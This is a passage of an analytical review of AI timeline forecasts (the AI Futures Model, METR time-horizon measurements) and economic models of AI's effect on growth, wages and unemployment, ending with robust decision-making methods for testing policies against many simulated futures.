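Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged several errors, promised corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland's revised model, already in preparation, let r vary and moved his median for superhuman coders to around 2030. It also came with tests of the superexponential curve and the research speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

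That conclusion needs less support than a median date does. In titotal's table, constant doubling at the 2024–2025 pace reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 without any superexponential curve. The conclusion does depend on using Jurkovic's lower threshold, because the same pace doesn't reach Lifland's until 2029.

Some readers defended the model as a check that its authors' broader views fitted known trends. Others argued that a rough model can guide action if it makes people consider an outcome they would otherwise ignore. If preparing for very fast progress costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, for example, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of such progress exceeds 5%, so the decision is the same at 15% as at 40%.

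titotal recommends plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty, and warns against actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast failed. These positions are closer than the dispute suggests. An unemployment fund that expands automatically is useful whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2037. Someone who abandons a career because the world will change in 2027 needs the date to be right. The 5% argument also needs evidence that the chance really is above 5%, and a curve that reaches infinity on schedule cannot supply it.

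### The successor model and its moving dates

In December 2025 the group released a new version, the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (judgment about which experiments are worth running), and then the feedback from automated research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the old model had neglected.

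Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and also tested one structural assumption. The model had used time horizons to estimate how much progress an Automated Coder requires. They tried replacing time horizons with AI companies' revenue and with coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. All three methods gave similar dates. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers only the first stage of the model, and the same people chose the parameters each time. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, so the choice of forecaster still moved the date by more than two years.

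Their simplified version of the uplift method is easy to test. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed from AI, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time to another value that the authors discuss gives:

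| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months, from Anthropic staff surveys | late 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | spring 2030 |

The present uplift, which an experiment can measure today, moves the date more than either assumption about the future.

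The forecasts moved again in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

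Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9), about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that showed a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes even the best human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a 1.2-fold effect in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually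 all tasks before 2028.

Filtering a model's runs in this way is less reliable when the evidence was unlikely under the model. The remaining runs come from the edge of the original range, where the parameters are most extreme, and the mismatch may mean that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

The 1.7 estimate of AI's effect is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which gives an AI effect of about 1.2 to 2.6 if AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its effect would be about 1.45. The 1.9 estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

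Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledged that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

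### Checking the dates against measurements

METR's latest measurements support fast progress but don't settle when powerful AI will arrive. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks to the test and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's original chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 1.5 months of work in about August 2027 and 10 years of work in autumn 2029. Both dates would be later at 80% success.

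The horizons themselves are hard to measure. Lee notes that METR's interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would shift a forecast by about five months, whereas the choice of threshold shifts it by about 25 months.

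Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to research. METR's update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, but METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Records of real work also show shorter time horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code.

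Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI is about 16 minutes, one thirty-third of what benchmark trends imply. That gap is about five doublings, so it would delay the forecasts by only 20 months if horizons on real work also doubled every four months. But Naam finds that horizons on real work grew much more slowly between June and October.

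## Economic models rerun with different assumptions

Economists use models of production to estimate how powerful AI would affect output, wages and jobs, which would be uncertain even if we knew when it would arrive. Their results differ widely. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

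### From 0.07% to 18%

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the lowest estimate. He assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the labour cost of each by 27%, and labour is about 57% of all costs, the gain is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.71% over ten years.

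Different parameters can raise this figure. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same kind of formula to their own reading of the evidence and, according to Cunningham, got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's result. But parameters alone can hardly account for the highest estimates. If AI did every task and halved the labour cost of each, the formula would give 0.5 × 0.57 = 28.5% over ten years, or about 2.5% a year.

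*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a model with a different structure and gets growth of 18% a year. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes the difference from Acemoglu's estimate as 25-fold, but it compares a yearly rate with his ten-year total. AI adds about 16 percentage points a year in Korinek and Suh's model (18% less the usual 2%) and 0.07 in Acemoglu's, a ratio of more than 200.

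AI Frontiers traces the spread in forecasts to three disagreements. The first is about which tasks AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough, where AI can do little better than imitate an average person. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps moving up. The second is about adoption. Goldman Sachs expects investors to pay for whatever works and forecasts an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth. OECD economists expect regulation and liability to slow firms down, and forecast roughly a third of that. The third is about whether AI can automate innovation, which might raise the growth rate permanently instead of giving the economy a one-time boost.

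Korinek and Suh's 18% doesn't need automated innovation. In their model, human work consists of many small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and the limit of what machines can do rises over time. In the "business as usual" scenario some tasks always remain for people, and output grows by 2% a year. In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task humans can, machines take over the last task within 20 years. Labour then becomes something that factories can produce. More output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and growth settles at

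(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18%

In the formula for the final growth rate, A is the yearly output of one unit of capital when machines can do everything, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, ρ measures how impatient households are, and η measures how reluctant they are to consume less now in return for more later. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, identifies the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress as the critical assumptions. They determine when growth takes off and what happens to wages on the way, but neither is in the formula. Raising η from 2 to 3 lowers the final growth rate from 18% to 12%, and reducing η from 2 to 1 raises it to 36%.

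One extra factor can also reverse the model's result for wages. In the "business as usual" scenario, wages rise forever. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply (such as land or minerals) that earns 10% of income, wages in that scenario peaked after about ten years.

### A task model with three scenarios for 2030

The model by Korinek and colleagues, which supplied the values for the m × d example, shows in more detail how assumptions affect wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The model divides US workers into the 62.4% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and the rest, such as electricians and builders, whose tasks AI does not directly affect in the model.

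AI performs a share m × d of all work and cuts the cost of that work by a factor that depends on a, the productivity gain measured in logarithms. To a first approximation, productivity rises by labour's share of income times m × d × a. In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3%. This is Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also add machines and computers.

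The rest of the model determines who gets the gain. AI can assist a worker or replace one. If it replaces a worker, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of capital, however small the cost saving. Some new tasks appear for people, but demand for cognitive workers falls. Their wages adjust slowly, so firms lay some of them off. Those workers look for jobs both inside and outside their old group of occupations, but searching outside it is much less effective because a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become a nurse.

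| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Work AI could affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of search outside own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
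| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8% and labour's share of income 60%. A seventh input, the share of unfilled jobs that employers in the other occupations advertise each month, works in the opposite direction to most of the others. It rises from a tenth in the modest scenario to half in the extreme one, which makes it easier for displaced workers to find jobs.

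In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra GDP goes to capital. Cognitive workers' combined pay falls by 31%, while wages in the other occupations rise by 33.6% because workers there are now scarce.

Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out. They use data on the use of Anthropic's model Claude and a government survey of firms to estimate that m was 14% and d was 10% in mid-2026, so AI was doing about 1.4% of all work. Reaching the extreme scenario's 30% by the start of 2030 would require a 21-fold increase in three and a half years, or a doubling about every nine and a half months. The modest scenario would require less than a threefold increase.

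### Results that survive and results that reverse

Korinek and colleagues reran the substantial and extreme scenarios with other values for two parameters that have little to do with AI itself. One is the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in the price of renting capital. When AI takes over tasks, firms need more machines and data centres. If these are slow to arrive, their owners can charge more, and the higher cost of capital eats into what is left for wages. The results for the extreme scenario, compared with no AI, are:

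| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (baseline) | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour's share of income | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

GDP rises and labour's share falls in every run, but the average wage rises only if the elasticity is high enough. Interpolating between the published values puts the threshold at about 1.7 in the extreme scenario and about 1.5 in the substantial one. The baseline of 3 is half a published long-run estimate, but Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install in a year or two. Anyone who expects shortages of chips or electricity has reason to choose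 a lower value.

The other parameter is the rigidity of cognitive wages. When demand for cognitive workers drops, their pay has to fall before firms will employ them all. Rigidity is the fraction of the gap that remains after a year. At 0.5 half the gap closes each year, while at 0.9 closing half of it takes about seven years. In the extreme scenario:

| Wage rigidity | 0 | 0.5 (baseline) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
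|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |

With the same assumptions about AI but fully flexible wages, the scenario of mass unemployment becomes one of near-full employment and a collapse in pay. Overall unemployment varies by 12 percentage points across the table, compared with eight between the modest and extreme scenarios. Fully flexible wages are a limiting case, since employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs. But even raising the wage parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 adds more than three points to unemployment, and Korinek and colleagues say economists have not agreed on its value.

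The total loss to cognitive workers varies much less across wage assumptions than the split between unemployment and lower pay. Their combined pay, calculated as their wage times the number still employed, falls by roughly 27% with the most rigid wages and 43% with fully flexible ones. A government that prepared only for unemployment might therefore miss most of the damage, because unemployment insurance does not help someone who keeps a job at a little over half the expected salary.

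The average wage is a poor guide here. It counts only people who still have jobs, so it rises from 1.6% above the no-AI path with flexible wages to 11.9% above it with the most rigid wages.

### Combinations that the scenarios leave out

The three scenarios differ in seven inputs. With three values each, these inputs allow 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the scenarios cover three of them. In those three, more capable AI is also more widely used, replaces more workers and creates fewer new tasks. A reader could easily conclude that severe disruption comes only with enormous growth, and that there will be plenty of money to compensate those who lose out.

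A footnote in the paper describes a case where this is false. It takes capability, adoption and productivity gains from the substantial scenario. The share of AI use that replaces workers, the number of new tasks and the difficulty of changing occupation come from the extreme one, and the elasticity of capital supply is 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2% above the no-AI path, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain. In the three-scenario table, the same compensation would take about 21% of the gain in the substantial scenario and 36% in the extreme one. (Cognitive pay is about 37% of GDP without AI, so a 31% loss is 11.6% of GDP, compared with a gain of 32.4%.)

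In the published tables, total labour income in the substantial scenario is higher than without AI by about 0.8% of GDP. Lowering the elasticity of capital supply to 1 turns this gain into a loss of about 1.4%, and adding the three inputs from the extreme scenario increases the loss to 4.3%. Scarce capital therefore accounts for a little under half of the change when counted first, and the more disruptive use of AI accounts for the rest. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" because it replaces workers without saving much money.

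Korinek and colleagues also used a public survey to separate the assumptions that each scenario groups together. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will replace workers and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. With the median answers, m is 44%, close to its value in the extreme scenario, but the share of AI use that replaces workers is 47%, slightly below its value in the modest scenario.

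Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately with the inputs from each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median results were GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, GDP gains were between 3% and 19%. That range leaves out some uncertainty, because every run used the same wage rigidity, capital supply and number of new tasks.

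The estimate of m also depends on how the questions were worded. It came from a list of eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Cognitive workers' answers about those tasks implied that AI could do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they put the figure at 27%. Using 27% instead would lower m from about 44% to 17%, which is below even the modest scenario.

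### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list several forces that the model lacks, and no rerun with other parameters can reveal their effect.

In the model, firms always sell what they produce, so it leaves out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending, which then causes more layoffs. It also leaves out financial crises and defaults. Both omissions probably make the extreme scenario too mild, at least in the short run.

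The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. This omission supports one of its more comforting results. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because AI can't do that work, and many of the people who lose their jobs move into those occupations. Capable robots would threaten both the wage gains and the jobs these workers move into.

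In the model, research speeds up only because a richer economy spends more on it, and the resulting ideas do not make AI better at automating tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6% larger than without AI, which Korinek and colleagues describe as a likely lower bound. The model excludes the feedback that leads some people to expect explosive growth, so its finding that innovation matters little before 2030 can't settle whether AI will automate innovation.

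### GATE and the test with added frictions

*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an economic model with a feedback loop. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment. Epoch AI put the model online so that anyone could change its settings. With the default settings, the model projects that world output will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both work on the model, call that result extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

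Adding three frictions to the model lowers its growth forecasts. Developers see only a tenth of the benefit of their research, investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. Without these frictions, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

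The conclusion that automation greatly speeds up growth therefore holds, though the size and timing of the effect change. But every run has the same structure, in which AI with enough computing power can do any task, including physical ones, without robots, and a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's welfare over time. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that varying the parameters cannot fully deal with such structural limits. Some of these limits make the forecast too low. For example, GATE holds productivity constant outside AI's own hardware and software, so AI in the model does not advance medicine or materials science.

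GATE's results also don't match current investment plans. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, which Potlogea and Ho compare with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The research friction barely changes the figure, and adding uncertain investors lowers it only from 24% of world output to 15%. Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because GATE assumes a planner who can foresee full automation and, unlike real investors, faces no competitors, regulators or lenders. Growth in GATE depends on this investment, so the dates it projects deserve much less trust than the general direction of its results.

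GATE's more serious limit for studying economic shocks is that it contains no wages, prices or interest rates. In the model, workers who lose a task either move to another at once or leave the labour force for good. GATE can produce fast growth, but it can't show whether that growth comes with falling pay, widespread defaults or a recession.

### Testing the demand collapse

Neither model can therefore test the collapse in consumer spending at the centre of Citrini's scenario. According to The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026), Citrini's essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning that measured output rises while the part of the economy that depends on wages shrinks.

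A short calculation shows how strong the mechanism would have to be. Suppose that each lost job destroys k further jobs through lower spending, that each of those destroys k more, and so on. The first loss is then multiplied by

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.2, a six-point rise in unemployment grows to 7.5 points. (The earlier figure of 7.2 points counted only the first round.) If k is 0.5, it grows to 12 points. The sum is finite as long as k is below 1, so the spiral stops by itself unless each lost job destroys at least one more.

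The newsletter *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* objects that Citrini's spiral has no natural brake and needs change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any precedent while every opposing force fails at once. The forces that Citadel expects to support demand would all reduce k, and together they only have to keep it below 1. This is a good argument against an endless spiral but a weaker one against a severe recession, because even a k of 0.5 would double the initial job losses.

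Citadel's reply, that owners will spend or reinvest their profits, can also be turned into a threshold. In the mixed case from the footnote, workers lose 4.3% of GDP and total output rises by 7.2%, so the owners of capital gain 11.5% of GDP. If workers cut their spending by 90 cents for each dollar of lost pay, owners have to spend or invest about 34% of their gain to keep total spending from falling, and about 96% to buy all the extra output as well. Between those two thresholds, total spending rises but firms can't sell everything at the old prices, so they have to cut prices or production.

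The extreme scenario would feed the spiral less than its unemployment rate suggests, because total pay doesn't fall. Gains in other occupations offset the losses of cognitive workers. Spending could still drop if those who lose income have large mortgages and cut back sharply while those who gain save. Capital owners' incomes in that scenario are 81% above the no-AI path, whereas shareholders in Citrini's story lose more than a third of their wealth. Both could happen if investors had paid too much for shares in the wrong companies, but the model has no stock market, so it can't show how likely that is.

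In Citrini's memo, unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. The extreme scenario reaches 11.9% only at the start of 2030, but without any loss of demand. Adding a feedback of k = 0.2 to its 8.1-point rise would bring the rate to about 13.9%, the same rate that results from raising wage rigidity from 0.5 to 0.75. At k = 0.5, the rate would reach 20%. Economists would need to estimate k for an economy in which high earners lose their jobs first. Data from ordinary recessions may be a poor guide because those recessions tend to hit lower-paid workers harder.

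## Policies tested against many simulated futures

A finance ministry has to set its budget before economists agree on how rigid wages are or how strongly layoffs reduce spending. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for choosing a policy under this kind of uncertainty. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds to millions of possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and change the policy to prevent the worst failures.

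Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), arguing that any small number of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong.

### Finding where a policy fails

The analysts start by listing the policies a government could choose, the uncertain factors outside its control, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them. In the formula Y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), Y is the measure of success, f represents the relationships, and the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are the policies and the uncertain factors.

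The retraining budget from the m × d example can illustrate the remaining steps. The budget is enough if AI affects no more than 15% of work. Capability (m) can now take any value from 0.2 to 0.5 and adoption (d) any value from 0.2 to 0.6, instead of two values each. If a computer draws 10,000 combinations evenly from these ranges, the budget runs out in about 3,800 of them, or 38%. Analysts can use this count to compare one policy with another, but it is not a 38% probability, because nobody knows whether all the combinations are equally likely in reality.

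The next step, scenario discovery, is to find a short description of the futures in which the policy fails. Analysts often use an algorithm called PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run and cuts a thin slice off one side, often about 5% of the runs. It chooses the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats. In the example, the first cut might remove the runs in which m is below 0.215. The budget fails in none of them, so the share of failures in the box rises from 38% to 40%. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small, so one bad cut does little damage.

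Two measures describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 38% |
| m above 0.30 and d above 0.35 | 90% | 83% |
| m above 0.35 and d above 0.40 | 64% | 99% |

Narrowing the box further raises density but lowers coverage. A ministry that wants early warning would use the middle row, which captures nine failures in ten but raises some false alarms. One that wants to be nearly certain before it spends more would use the last row. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, because officials can remember "capability above 30% and adoption above 35%" but not a list of nine thresholds.

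The ministry then revises the policy. A budget sized for a future in which AI affects 20% of work would run out in only 16% of the runs, but it would cost more in every future. A cheaper option may be to keep the small budget and expand it when events approach the edge of the box. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying such triggers to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Both examples concern capability, but the box also depends on adoption, so the ministry would need a trigger for that too.

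The analysts run the revised policy through the same futures and look for new failures. When Lempert and colleagues did this for global sustainable development, they found that no fixed strategy was robust and turned to strategies that change as new information arrives.

### Measuring regret

A policy can do badly in a future because it was a poor choice or because every choice would have done badly. Regret separates the two. It is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy would have had there:

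R(p, j) = maxₖ V(k, j) − V(p, j)

V(p, j) is the value of policy p in future j, and k runs over all the available policies. Suppose a government must choose between policies A and B, and there are three possible futures:

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Value of B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret of B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 3 for A and 2 for B, so a government that wants to minimise its maximum regret can choose B without assigning probabilities to the futures.

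A might still be better once the futures are given probabilities. Let q be the probability of Future 1, and let the other two be equally likely. The expected value of A is 6q + (2 − 1)(1 − q)/2, or 0.5 + 5.5q. For B it is 4q + (3 + 2)(1 − q)/2, or 2.5 + 1.5q. A has the higher expected value only when q is above 50%. An official who puts q at 10% and one who puts it at 45% can therefore agree on B.

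An even more cautious rule, max-min, picks the policy with the best worst case. It also selects B, because B's worst result is 2 and the other policy's is −1. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods that climate economists use, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative. A disaster that no policy can prevent is less likely to dominate a decision based on regret. If both policies did 10 points worse in Future 3, every regret in the table would stay the same.

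### Sytsma's 81 policy packages

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) uses robust decision making (RDM) to examine how a government can encourage AI-driven growth without a large rise in inequality, a question close to the scenarios of mass unemployment.

Sytsma's model has two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people do now, as when a bank's software starts to assess loan applications that staff used to read. Vertical automation improves machines at tasks they already do, as when the bank's fraud-detection software becomes more accurate. A government can encourage or discourage each kind, and Sytsma compared 81 packages of such incentives and disincentives.

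He ran the packages through thousands of futures, varying how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how complementary different tasks are. Complementarity affects who gains from better machines. If a bank needs both fraud detection and human advice to serve a customer, cheaper fraud detection makes the advice more valuable. If machines can easily replace the advice too, the bank will shift work to them.

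Sytsma judged each package by the yearly growth in income and inequality, and by its regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best package in the same future. He also judged each package by its robustness, which he defined as the probability of reaching the desired outcome across the simulated futures, and looked for threshold values at which a package began to succeed or fail.

All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. This is probably because better fraud detection raises output without taking another task away from the bank's staff. But a package could include these incentives and still do badly because of its other parts.

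The right policy for horizontal automation was less clear. Some successful packages strongly encouraged both kinds of automation, while others encouraged vertical automation and held back horizontal automation. The choice between them depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. For a government that wants growth to at least match its historical pace while limiting inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation. Unions, professional standards and the tax system could provide those limits without new restrictions.

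Many policy packages achieved moderate growth. As the growth target rose, fewer succeeded, and those that did needed more specific technological conditions. Accepting more inequality did not remove this problem. A government that aims for growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy therefore depends on a narrow set of futures, even if its analysts simulate many.

### What stayed the same in every run

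All of Sytsma's runs used the same model, which divided automation into two kinds and let policymakers influence each separately. In practice, a single upgrade to a bank's software might improve fraud detection and also take over part of the loan officers' work. Sytsma recommends research on how to tell the two kinds apart at the level of a firm or industry, which suggests that governments cannot yet reliably aim a subsidy at just one. The policy that did best in the simulations may therefore be hard to carry out.

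The growth measure also limits what the study can show about sudden shocks. A compound annual growth rate depends only on the economy's size at the start and end of the period. An economy that shrinks by 10% and then recovers can have the same rate over twenty years as one that grows smoothly, although millions of people may lose their homes in the downturn. A government worried about a crash would need a measure of the worst year.

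*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a later study, shows how much results can depend on a model's structure. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI systems work autonomously and can copy themselves. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, yearly growth was higher in the Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. By 2045, the Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World's. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large, so a minority of runs with enormous growth probably pulled the figure up. The most important inputs were the computing power needed to run an AI agent and the amount invested in computing. Every Agent World run assumes that developers have solved AI safety problems, so the 3.8 points are an estimate of what autonomous AI might add if it causes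 no disaster.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a 2026 paper on climate policy, tests policies against differences in model structure as well as uncertain parameters. It builds many versions of a climate-economy model from different components, averages over the uncertain parameters within each version, and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the versions. This approach favours faster cuts in emissions. A finance ministry could similarly test its retraining budget in the task model of Korinek and colleagues, in GATE and in a model in which layoffs reduce spending. If the budget failed only in the last model, the ministry would know which disagreement among economists it most needed to settle.

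### Futures written by hand

Most governments and organisations that plan for AI shocks use a handful of written futures instead of thousands of simulated ones. In 2023, the Government Office for Science developed the first version of *AI Scenarios 2030* from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, and experts then voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they considered most diverse and informative.

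The 2026 version has six uncertainties: capability, access to AI models, security, adoption, labour displacement and international cooperation. Each has a score from 1 to 5, and the report again describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations. The scenarios assume no policy response from the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and consider how each would fare.

Written scenarios can include causes that nobody has put into a model. In "Slow Burn", the mildest of the five scenarios, AI progress slows and a fall in the AI market in 2028 reduces credit and business investment but does not cause a recession. In "Open Frontier", cheap open models lower the value of the leading AI companies and set off a wider correction. GATE and the model of Korinek and colleagues could not produce these events because neither has a stock market. The events matter for policy because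 a retraining fund that depends on taxes from AI companies would lose revenue in both futures, even though AI is weaker than expected.

Scenario writers' beliefs determine which combinations of conditions they leave out. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although law, culture or limited access could prevent it. None of its five scenarios describes very capable AI that few people use. A plan to pay for public services out of AI-driven growth could succeed in all five and fail in that future. A computer that sampled capability and adoption independently would quickly find this failure.

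The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, used only two futures. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* explains that scenarios give people something concrete to discuss instead of an abstract debate about probabilities. In July 2026 the organisation and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI, brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies to Washington. In the "Slow" future for 2030, disruption is gradual and workers get fewer hours than they want or less predictable pay. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Participants looked for policies worth starting in 2026 in either case and voted on them.

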